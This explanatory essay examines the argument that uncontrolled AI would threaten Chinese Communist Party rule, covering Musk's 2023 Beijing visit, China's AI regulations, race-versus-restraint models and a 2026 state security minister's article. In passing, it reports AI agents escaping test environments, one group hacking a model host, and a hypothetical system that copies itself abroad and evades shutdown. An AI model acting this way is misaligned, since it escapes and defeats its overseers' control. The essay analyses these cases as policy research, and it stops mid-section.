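# Telling authoritarian governments that uncontrolled AI threatens their own rule

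## What the argument says and where it has been used

In the regime-security argument, outsiders tell authoritarian rulers that an AI system beyond human control would take power away from the people who have it now. Those rulers would therefore have a selfish reason to restrain the technology, even if they had no moral concern about it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, is the best-known person who says he has tried this argument on Chinese leaders. He visited Beijing and Shanghai from 30 May to 1 June 2023.

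### Musk's account of the visit

In a live audio discussion on Twitter with US Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher on 12 July 2023, Elon Musk said he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) could usurp the Communist Party's power (Butts, 2023, *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*). He thought the point had "resonated", because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". He also thought the Chinese government was worried about this risk and was now acting on regulation.

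Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, did not believe it. The Washington Times (2023) reports that he put China on "team genocidal communism" and asked, "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" He expected Beijing to use AI in the near term for "total techno totalitarian control". Anna Edgerton, who covered the call for Bloomberg, lists Taiwan and the use of technology against the Uighurs among his reasons. These are objections to trusting China as a partner, and they barely address Musk's narrower claim, because a party can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to cooperate on it. If anything, a government that wants total control has more to lose from AI it cannot control.

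Musk had a personal stake in the story, and on the call he admitted to "some vested interests in China". Tesla's Shanghai factory had built over half of the Teslas sold worldwide in the previous year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip*. The story was also useful to him in Washington. He told the two congressmen that the biggest obstacle to AI regulation outside China was the fear that Beijing would not join in, and a Party leadership frightened of AI would remove that obstacle.

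Musk's account of the conversation is the only one. MIT Technology Review used Chinese government readouts and sightings on social media to establish that he met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, on 30 May, two more ministers the next day, and Shanghai's Party secretary on 1 June. Reuters also reported a meeting with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, which neither Musk nor the government had made public. According to the magazine's summary of the meetings, Musk opposed decoupling US and Chinese supply chains and thanked the commerce minister for help during the Shanghai lockdown. The summary doesn't mention AI. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Musk's remarks on 13 July, the spokesman, Wang Wenbin, replied that China favoured "human-centred intelligence" and an international mechanism open to all. As quoted in the Reuters story that TechCentral carried, Wang neither confirmed nor denied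 Musk's account.

### Whether the visit produced regulation

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, tells a stronger version of the story. His institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In CNBC's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024), he recalled Musk telling him about a high-level meeting in "early 2023". Tegmark said that Musk "got a very strong reaction" and that less than a month later China "came out with their first AI regulations".

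The dates do not support this. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and public-facing AI services, issued its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before Musk landed. That date appears on the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, note that the comment period closed on 10 May. The preamble to the official text of the final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records that the CAC adopted them at a meeting on 23 May, a week before the visit. The final rules are dated 10 July. The CAC published them on 13 July, six weeks after Musk flew home and one day after his call with the congressmen, and they took effect on 15 August.

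The April draft draws on two earlier sets of Chinese AI rules, one for recommendation algorithms and one for "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, audio and video). Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their algorithms since 2022, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

A warning from Musk on 31 May could still, in principle, have reached someone with a say over the final wording. After the CAC adopted the text, six other bodies had to agree to it, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Reuters lists the industry minister among the people Musk met.

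The problem is that the rules became looser between the April draft and the July text. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, concludes that the final rules are more tolerant of an immature technology and do more to encourage it. The April draft covered research and development as well as public services. The July text exempts any company or institute that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It also drops the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. An official who had just become afraid of superintelligence would be unlikely to start by exempting laboratories, since that is where one would first appear.

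No clause in China's final rules deals with an AI system escaping control. Both versions protect the Party's rule by banning generated content that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in The Star in February 2026 that California's new law makes companies plan for a system that exceeds human control, while China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection.

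Musk's first public comments on the trip also cast doubt on the idea that he prompted the rules. The Korea Times (2023) reported that on the Monday after he left, he said he understood from his conversations that China "will be initiating AI regulation". By that account, officials told him about a plan they already had. The Party leadership had AI on the agenda of a national security meeting that same week, so his hosts may have been thinking about the subject before he raised it.

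The generative AI rules are not evidence that Musk's warning impressed anyone, and anyone who cites them as proof that the argument works is relying on a sequence of events that did not happen. Musk may well have given the warning as he describes, and a minister may have thought about it afterwards.

### The terms

Musk was talking about **loss of control**, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Control here means a guarantee that a system will act as intended, as it does in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. An example of loss of control would be a system in a Chinese data centre that has already copied itself to servers abroad, and so keeps pursuing its own plan after both its developer and the government have ordered a shutdown.

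**Misuse** is harm done by people who use AI deliberately. The same MIT Technology Review newsletter that covered Musk's trip describes a case in which Chinese fraudsters used generative AI to impersonate a victim's contacts and ask for money. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told Zhao (2025) in an interview for a Chinese technology outlet that misuse was a more urgent danger than an AI takeover, which people had not understood very well. The difference matters a great deal to a ruler in practice, because misuse has a culprit, and an authoritarian state already has police, censors and courts to deal with culprits. An official who hears only that "AI threatens the Party" may reasonably assume the threat is misuse, such as dissidents using chatbots.

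**Regime security** is the survival in power of a particular ruling group, as distinct from the safety of the country or its people. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) describes how Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, "grew too powerful". Regulators stopped its stock market listing and forced a restructuring, and Ma largely disappeared from view. The article treats this as part of a wider expansion of regulation, which it blames for a fall in the number of new Chinese start-ups from over 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. If that reading is right (regulators' motives are hard to establish from outside), the leadership accepted serious economic damage to deal with a rival centre of power. People who use the regime-security argument assume it would treat a dangerous AI project the same way.

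Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. **Track I** talks are between governments, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. **Track 1.5** talks mix outside experts with officials attending in a private capacity. A university workshop would count if a foreign ministry arms-control specialist joined and spoke only for herself. **Track II** talks involve only non-officials. Examples include the dialogue on AI and international security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, which is listed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute on China.

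Musk was a private businessman talking to ministers acting in their official capacity, with no delegation and no agreed record, so his trip fits none of these.

### What unofficial talks can deliver

Most people in a position to use the argument will do so in Track 1.5 or Track II meetings. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, write that participants in such meetings can compare safety practices and lessons from regulation. Participants can also look for "red lines" that no developer should cross, discuss how an AI catastrophe might happen, and sketch institutions that governments might later set up, such as an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel.

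A professor at a Track II meeting has no authority to promise that Beijing will license large training runs, and neither does an official who attends privately. Participants can only pass an argument in one direction and a reaction in the other, and neither is passed on reliably. The Chinese participant decides whether to report the argument upward, in what words and to whom, and the foreign participant never sees that report. The reaction that comes back is one person's impression of a polite conversation. Musk's report that the argument "resonated" is a similar impression, although he was talking to ministers.

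At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders convened a discussion on Capitol Hill with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, presented their remarks alongside a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House and the Chinese government were considering putting AI on the agenda of a summit between Trump and Xi. A public event like this may help make a subject respectable for officials to discuss, but it is a poor place to tell Chinese guests that their government could fall.

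Guest and Williams also describe two ways in which unofficial talks can do damage. One is proliferation, in which participants pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems. The other is unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems are, sometimes by a participant who thinks candour will build trust. The regime-security argument by itself carries little risk of either, since it contains no technical information and "potential pathways to catastrophic AI accidents" are on their list of safer topics. The risk comes if the argument succeeds, because a listener who accepts the warning will ask how to control such a system, and some of the answers are techniques that also make AI more useful to whoever holds it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. This makes the model easier to steer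 and therefore a better product or weapon.

### Who else has said it

The idea appeared before Musk's visit in a South China Morning Post column, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, which argued that Beijing had to compete for superintelligence "even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control". The columnist recalled that a Chinese platform had withdrawn a chatbot after it said its Chinese dream was to live in America, and suggested not trying the same with an AI smarter than its censors.

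Among well-known AI scientists, Tegmark comes closest to Musk's version. "Even if the U.S. didn't exist," he told CNBC in late 2024, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or outsmarts people), "because they want to be in control". Musk says he tried to change the minds of Chinese officials, while Tegmark was telling a Western audience that the United States "doesn't need to convince China". In the same article, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that she "would not count on" it, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what the technology may do at home.

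Other statements that sound similar make the weaker and broader claim that every state has an interest in keeping control. Tegmark himself switches to it. He told Davies (2024) in November of that year that "losing control of AGI is just like walking right off a cliff", and that it would then be "game over for humanity".

Hinton has for years described an AI takeover as a threat to all countries. In May 2023, in remarks to CNN quoted in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023), he compared it to nuclear war, which everyone loses, and said that "we're all in the same boat". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that "all countries want to prevent that" and that any country that found a way to stop a takeover would gladly share it, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Two months later,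 in a *Financial Times* interview relayed by Chang and Hsiao in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, he credited many Chinese officials with a deeper understanding of the existential risk. He did not mention the Party's hold on power in any of these public remarks, even when speaking to a Chinese outlet in Shanghai.

Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has appealed to shared interest on different grounds, the risk of misuse. In June 2026, in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he gave the example of a model designed in one country that someone in a second country uses to attack a third. That risk gives governments a reason to police one another's models even if no AI ever escapes control.

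The claim that "all states share an interest in keeping control" applies equally to an official in an authoritarian government and to his American counterpart. "Your party would lose power" is about his party in particular, and it treats as a loss something that many people outside his government, and some inside his country, would welcome if AI were not the cause.

### The argument in full

Developers may soon build an AI system far more capable than the people who run a state, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will do what its makers intend. If its makers lose control of it, the Chinese Communist Party will not be able to control it either, because the Party governs through companies, officials and soldiers who follow orders. The system would then take the Party's power or make it worthless, whether engineers in Shenzhen or California had built it. The Party wants to keep its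 power more than almost anything else, so it has its own reason, whatever other governments do, to stop Chinese developers from building or releasing systems that they cannot show to be controllable, and then to press other countries to accept the same limit.

People who make this argument differ in how much they ask governments to do. Musk spoke of oversight, regulation and a cooperative international framework, and an official who fully accepted the warning could meet that request by adding a registration requirement. Tegmark wants national standards that prevent companies from building uncontrollable AGI, followed by a moratorium that the US and China would urge on all other countries.

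## Checking whether the conclusion follows

The argument needs five premises to get from a danger to a policy:

1. An AI system may escape human control.
2. If one did, the ruling party would lose power.
3. The party's leaders put staying in power ahead of their other aims.
4. They cannot remove the danger with controls at home.
5. Restraint would cost them less than the danger does.

Restraint means limits on AI development that a government negotiates with its rivals and then keeps. Most officials could accept the first three statements and still refuse to negotiate, because those statements show only that a ruler has a problem. An agreement with other countries is the solution only if domestic controls would leave much of the danger in place and the agreement wouldn't create a bigger one.

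### What most officials can grant

The evidence that AI may escape control is much stronger than it was when Musk visited Beijing. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, an American developer, broke out during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Neither incident came close to threatening a government, but the premise is only that escape is possible.

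A Chinese official can accept all this and still think of escape as an American problem. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worries American developers. Her column follows this with the suggestion that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". An official who thinks this way sees little need to restrain Chinese AI yet.

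If the escaped system were a superintelligence, the Party would almost certainly lose power. Americans who want to win a race to build superintelligence say it would overwhelm any other country's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, a system that stopped obeying could also overwhelm the country that built it. China's army would be no better able to stop such a system than America's.

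The premise is much weaker for less capable AI systems. If one escaped and shut down a province's power grid, that would be a disaster, but one that governments usually survive, and the Party might gain new emergency powers from it.

The Party could also lose power slowly. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a state that relies on AI built with the state's own values. The AI's output repeats what the Party already believes, officials take it for an impartial assessment, and they seem to be in control until the regime fails. This happens without any AI escaping, because the officials hand over their judgement voluntarily.

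There is good evidence that the leaders will sacrifice a lot for control, but they don't always choose more of it. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Between 2020 and late 2022, when many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and gutted the for-profit tutoring industry. Then ChatGPT appeared, economic growth fell to 3.1%, and people protested against the Covid lockdowns. The leadership gave up some control over AI so that Chinese companies could catch up. Singer and Sheehan describe this as the background to the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023, which Chinese scholars argued for openly and companies such as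 Baidu lobbied for quietly.

A leader who cared only about keeping power could have made both choices, because unemployment and technological weakness threaten the Party too. So the premise is plausible, but wanting to keep power can lead a government to speed up AI development as easily as to be cautious.

The argument also treats the Party as one person. A minister who would lose his job this year for slowing down a leading company may not worry much about something that could remove the whole Party in ten years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a game between two states and acknowledges a similar weakness, since real policy comes out of many smaller contests inside each country.

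### Remler's objection

In September 2026, Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, questioned whether fear of AI would lead China to cooperate. He spoke to the Los Angeles Times in the same week that China's minister of state security warned in print about runaway AI and Party control. Remler had no doubt that the Party would dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see "an international issue requiring a negotiated solution", particularly "from a perceived position of disadvantage".

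Part of his point is that a frightened government can act alone, and Beijing has started to. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over what an agent decides. If the Party became very frightened, it could go much further and forbid Chinese companies to train the most capable systems. A ban would be harder to enforce on the Party's own army and ministries, but so would a treaty.

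The best reply is that a foreign system could also escape and reach China. *MAD problem*, an article on whether the United States and China can agree on guardrails, quotes Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, as saying at the April 2026 event in the US Capitol, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." Chinese rules for Chinese laboratories, however strict, would not prevent a laboratory in California from losing control of a system that can copy itself across the internet.

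This reply succeeds against anyone who says that home controls are enough, but it leaves an official with several options besides a treaty. He could improve the defences of Chinese networks, perhaps with Chinese AI. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less useful. He could also argue for building a stronger Chinese system first. The worst option is an attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state that sees a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the data centres. Persuading a Chinese general that American AI could end Party rule therefore gives him a reason to consider sabotage as well as a reason to negotiate.

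Remler's remark about disadvantage is easier to dispute. Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, told the same newspaper that China appears more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. Both could be right, because the weaker side gains a great deal from a pause that stops the leader from pulling away. It also has the most to fear from a pause that the leader secretly breaks or that keeps it permanently behind.

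Chinese commentators have noticed the second problem. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Party-run Global Times, says that talk of "arms control" could write the existing technological gap into international rules. American supporters of a slowdown have given them grounds for suspicion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, as saying that a key part of slowing down is to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

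There is plenty of distrust on the American side too. Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. Senior US officials also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

Beijing has nevertheless treated the subject as partly international. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written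 statement from the talks included that agreement. The talks still went further than Remler's objection would lead one to expect, though neither government has promised to build less.

### What restraint could cost

An official who accepts that foreign AI is dangerous still has to weigh that danger against the risk of holding back. AI helps a ruling party stay in power, partly through surveillance, and weakness in AI could leave it exposed to rivals. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* describes a worst case in which a shortage of computing power turns China into a "backwater", and reports that analysts in China admit in private that their AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips. They would see restraint as a second handicap on top of the one Washington has already imposed.

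It's possible to grant the whole danger and still reject restraint, as the South China Morning Post columnist did before Musk's trip.

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad loss of control must be before a state does better by pausing. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a state that pauses before it wins has none. They apply this to two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. According to their formulas, pausing is the better choice if loss of control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good when the rival also pauses, or about 8.9 times as bad when the rival races.

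The thresholds are higher for the state that is behind. If its rival would win 73% of races run on equal terms, its two thresholds are about 2.8 and 13.4, and the leader's are about 0.4 and 4.3. The weaker state has to fear loss of control much more than the leader does before it has the same reason to stop. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

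The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Even so, the results do not strongly support that cause. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest only if the state rates the danger highly enough, and they think competition still dominates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding growing risks such as misuse to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

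The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how a group of racers can rationally accept danger. In each round, two careful players earn 1 each and two careless players earn 2 each, and a player earns more that round by being careless, whatever the other does. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful expect 59 points each. Two who are always careless expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do better by being careless together if the chance of disaster is below about 13%. An official who puts the danger at 5% and wants to survive could rationally make the same choice.

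Roussel and colleagues give each state only two choices, pause or race. They acknowledge that a third choice, continuing to develop AI with more attention to safety, would be more realistic. Home controls are roughly this third choice, and once they are included, a state has to prefer an agreement to home controls as well as to racing.

### What "your party" adds to "everyone"

If an escaped AI killed everyone, it would kill the Party's leaders too, so a warning about humanity is already a warning about the Party. Katzke and Futerman quote the scholar Nathan Sears, who similarly says that no state can outlive the human race.

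They agree with him, but explain why a government might build the dangerous system anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate America. If the United States considers domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead because building carries the lower risk.

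An official in Beijing can make the same comparison with the countries reversed, and the regime-security argument gives him a reason to. If he cares only about the Party's power, losing it to an AI is no worse than losing it to the United States, but if he also thinks about his children, extinction is far worse than coming second. Appealing to the Party's survival may get his attention, but it can also make an agreement look less attractive.

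Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a different approach in *Ahead of Beijing*. They went to China in spring 2026 as researchers and policy practitioners to discuss loss of control, which they call a common cause.

"Your party" does add something in cases where the population survives and the regime doesn't, such as the slow failure in Small Wars Journal or a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, one person gains access to millions of superintelligent systems and uses them to seize power. This is misuse, because the AI does what that person wants, but a ruler has an obvious reason to fear it. The remedy is to watch his own laboratories, generals and security chiefs, which doesn't require a treaty.

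### A worked example

Suppose a ruling party estimates its risk of losing power over the next twenty years from three sources: its own AI escaping, a foreign AI escaping, and falling behind a rival. The numbers below are invented and given in percentage points. Adding them is a simplification that introduces little error when the risks are small.

| Policy | Own AI | Foreign AI | Falling behind | Total |
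|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Status quo | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Tighter controls at home | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Mutual restraint, both sides comply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Restraint while the rival cheats | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

The risk is lowest, at 6, if both sides keep the deal, and highest, at 16, if the rival breaks it. If the chance that the rival complies is *p*, the expected risk from signing is 6*p* + 16(1 − *p*), or 16 − 10*p*. Home controls give a risk of 11 whatever the rival does. The deal is therefore better only if 16 − 10*p* is less than 11, which requires *p* to be above 50%.

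People who argue for a treaty often compare it with doing nothing, which makes it look easier to justify than it is. The deal needs only a 30% chance of compliance to improve on the status quo's 13 points. A party that believes the chance is 40% should prefer the deal to doing nothing, but prefer home controls to the deal.

Now suppose the party thinks foreign AI is a small danger, with a risk of 1 in every case except the one where both sides restrain themselves, when it is 0. The four totals become 8, 6, 4 and 11. The expected risk from a deal is now 11 − 7*p*, which must be below 6, so the chance of compliance must exceed five-sevenths, or about 71%.

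The threshold rises because the party gains less from the deal. If the rival cheats, the party is still 5 points worse off than it would have been with home controls. If the rival complies, the party is now only 2 points better off, down from 5. So the case for a treaty depends heavily on Xue Lan's point about foreign systems. A speaker who spends the whole meeting on the danger from Chinese AI is arguing for Chinese regulation rather than a treaty.

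The harm from being cheated matters just as much. If the risk from falling behind rose to 5 points instead of 9 when a rival cheated, the first threshold would drop from 50% to about 17%. Quick detection would reduce the harm by giving the cheat less time to build a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this effect in its model of a broken agreement, where rapid detection might leave the first side to defect with only about an even chance of winning the race that follows.

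The example can also show the difference between "your party" and "everyone". So far it has counted all ways of losing power as equally bad. Suppose the official decides that losing power to an escaped AI is twice as bad as losing it by falling behind, because the AI might kill him and his family as well. After doubling the two AI columns in the table, home controls score 19, a deal that both sides keep scores 9, and a deal that the rival breaks scores 23. The chance of compliance now has to be only about 29% for the deal to match home controls.

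Even with these changes, home controls keep their main advantage, which is that they don't require trusting the rival. In the table, they cut the risk from 13 to 11 even if the rival lies, cheats or refuses to talk. A government can adopt them immediately, without inspectors or a summit. Tegmark's remark to CNBC about China's own incentive already implied this.

The table keeps the risk from falling behind at 3, but the controls would raise it by slowing Chinese companies. If strict rules raised it by more than 2 points, the party would be safer with no new rules. Testing requirements and reliable ways to shut a system down would probably raise it by less than that, but a ban on large training runs might well raise it by more. Even if the controls didn't raise it at all, 6 of the remaining 11 points of risk would come from foreign AI.

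Some forms of cooperation reduce that foreign risk without requiring much trust. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US–China dialogue that Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting is meant for sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Suppose honest warnings through such a channel would cut the risk from foreign AI from 6 points to 5. If the rival stays silent, the risk remains at 6 points, and the party has lost almost nothing by agreeing to listen.

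Someone who uses the regime-security argument should therefore ask first for domestic controls, then for exchanges that do little harm if the other side is dishonest. The Party's fear of losing power cannot show that the rival would keep to mutual limits on development, so a request for those limits needs a separate argument.

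## What the Chinese state already says about AI and Party rule

Chinese officials already recognize that AI could threaten the Party. Since 2014 the state has had a security doctrine centred on the Party's hold on power, and since 2023 the leadership has applied it to AI. Some officials and state researchers also write about AI systems escaping human control. The regime-security argument depends on connecting these two concerns, so it matters whether anyone in the Chinese state has already done so.

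### Political security and the word *anquan*

Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. "Holistic" refers to the range of fields it covers. Xi's first list had eleven, including the economy, culture, the environment and nuclear safety, and the Party has since added others, such as biosecurity, data and AI.

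Xi's formula gives some fields of security more weight than others. The people's security is the purpose of the whole effort, political security (政治安全) is its root and economic security is its base. Political security means protecting the Party's rule, the political system and the official ideology. The 2015 National Security Law has similar priorities. It defines national security by listing what should be free from danger, and it lists state power (国家政权) before sovereignty, territory and the people's welfare.

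Chinese doctrine does not separate the regime's security from the country's, because it holds that the country cannot be safe unless the Party rules. An official therefore might not hear "the Party could lose power" as an appeal to self-interest, since keeping the Party in power counts as the public interest whenever he speaks on the record.

The word *anquan* (安全) causes a different problem, because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security" for spies, thieves and saboteurs. Xinhua translated 安全治理 as "security governance" in its English account of a Party meeting in 2023, while the official English title of a 2024 technical framework uses "safety governance". Neither translation is wrong. A foreigner who proposes cooperation on "AI *anquan*" may be thinking of reliable ways to shut a system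 down while his listener is thinking of rumours and foreign spies, and both could leave believing they had agreed.

In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" (安全可控) has long described equipment that does not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers. A call for "controllable" (可控) AI can therefore mean AI that obeys people, AI that runs on Chinese chips, or both.

In October 2018, years before ChatGPT, Xi told the Party's top leaders at a Politburo study session to study and guard against AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, quoted that instruction again in a June 2026 article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, which called AI a "key variable" for national security.

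The official link between AI and political security dates from 30 May 2023, the day Musk met the foreign minister in Beijing. Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission that day, and its readout listed safeguarding political security as the first task ahead, followed by improving the "security governance" of internet data and AI. The link is loose, because the readout lists the two tasks together without explaining how AI might hurt the Party.

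The leadership also kept promoting AI rather than coming to see it mainly as a danger. At another Politburo session on 25 April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance, practical applications, a nationwide mobilisation of resources and development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the missing explanation in an article published on 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. Chen's ministry (the MSS) handles civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence. The article appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a CAC magazine, under a title that means roughly "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development".

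Chen begins with Xi's thinking on AI, arranged under eight headings. The first, in Cowhig's 2026 translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, is that AI is a strategic technology and China must treat it as a strategic industry. The second introduces security as the "baseline requirement" for development, with innovation as the main driving force.

He then lists six risks. The Chinese wording is in *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, and in summary they are:

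1. Political security. "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, generated text and images, and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, spread harmful information and stir up antagonism. Chen calls this opinion warfare and "cognitive warfare" (an attempt to change how a population thinks). He describes it as a direct threat to China's political security, its system and its ideology.
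2. Cyberattacks. AI makes it much cheaper to find software flaws and write malicious code. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and says that cyber conflict has become fully automated, with AI fighting AI.
3. Spying and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users also send sensitive material abroad through foreign AI products, and outsiders can take remote control of devices through popular open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters".
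4. Technological monopoly. "Certain countries" use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. Disruption of social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may worsen existing prejudices, companies may misuse personal information, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision. Laws have not kept up.
6. War. Whoever has the algorithms for better sensing, judgement and targeting gains the initiative on the battlefield. Chen's example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

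The threat to the Party in the first item is misuse of AI, and all the culprits Chen describes are human. To show the scale of his concern, he says that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.

Autonomous AI is not one of the six headings, and Chen does not use the term 失控 (loss of control) in describing the risks. The closest he comes is a worry about accountability when nobody is clearly responsible for an automated decision. The cyberattacks he describes run by themselves, but on behalf of a country or an organisation. He does not cite that summer's escapes from American and British test environments, which were recent enough to use as examples of AI acting without human direction.

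The fourth risk makes it harder to argue for restraint, because Chen considers being kept away from advanced technology a security problem in itself. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, describes this passage as criticizing the United States without naming it. If an American visitor says both countries should slow down, an official who thinks like Chen already has reason to class the request as a security threat.

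Chen proposes seven remedies, listed in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, with the Party controlling the internet and data and turning the advantages of its leadership into effective AI governance. The second is closer coordination between departments, and the third is better early warning, including a platform for supervising AI security and regular guidance on risks. The fourth is more research on chips, development frameworks and applications, supported by shared data pools and a national computing network. The last three are stronger laws, public education and international cooperation.

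The main English-language account from Chinese state media omits Chen's first remedy, which was more Party control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) includes the threat to "political, institutional and ideological security", but its list of solutions starts with coordination among government departments. The omission may be ordinary editing, but a foreigner who relied on this account would think Chen had answered a political threat with a programme of technical administration.

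Some of the programme could still help with loss of control. A monitoring platform might catch an agent behaving strangely, and Chen wants specific laws on AI research and development, which would cover the laboratories that the 2023 generative AI rules exempt. But his research drive could work against this by making Chinese systems more capable sooner. None of the seven remedies, as these outlets describe them, limits how capable a system may become.

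### How two newspapers read it

Within days, two American newspapers had given their readers quite different ideas of what Chen was afraid of.

The Los Angeles Times said that China's spy chief had warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". Most readers would conclude that he feared an AI takeover, because the story was about rogue agents, self-improving systems and machines that nobody can control. By itself, the phrase could also mean capabilities that are growing very fast.

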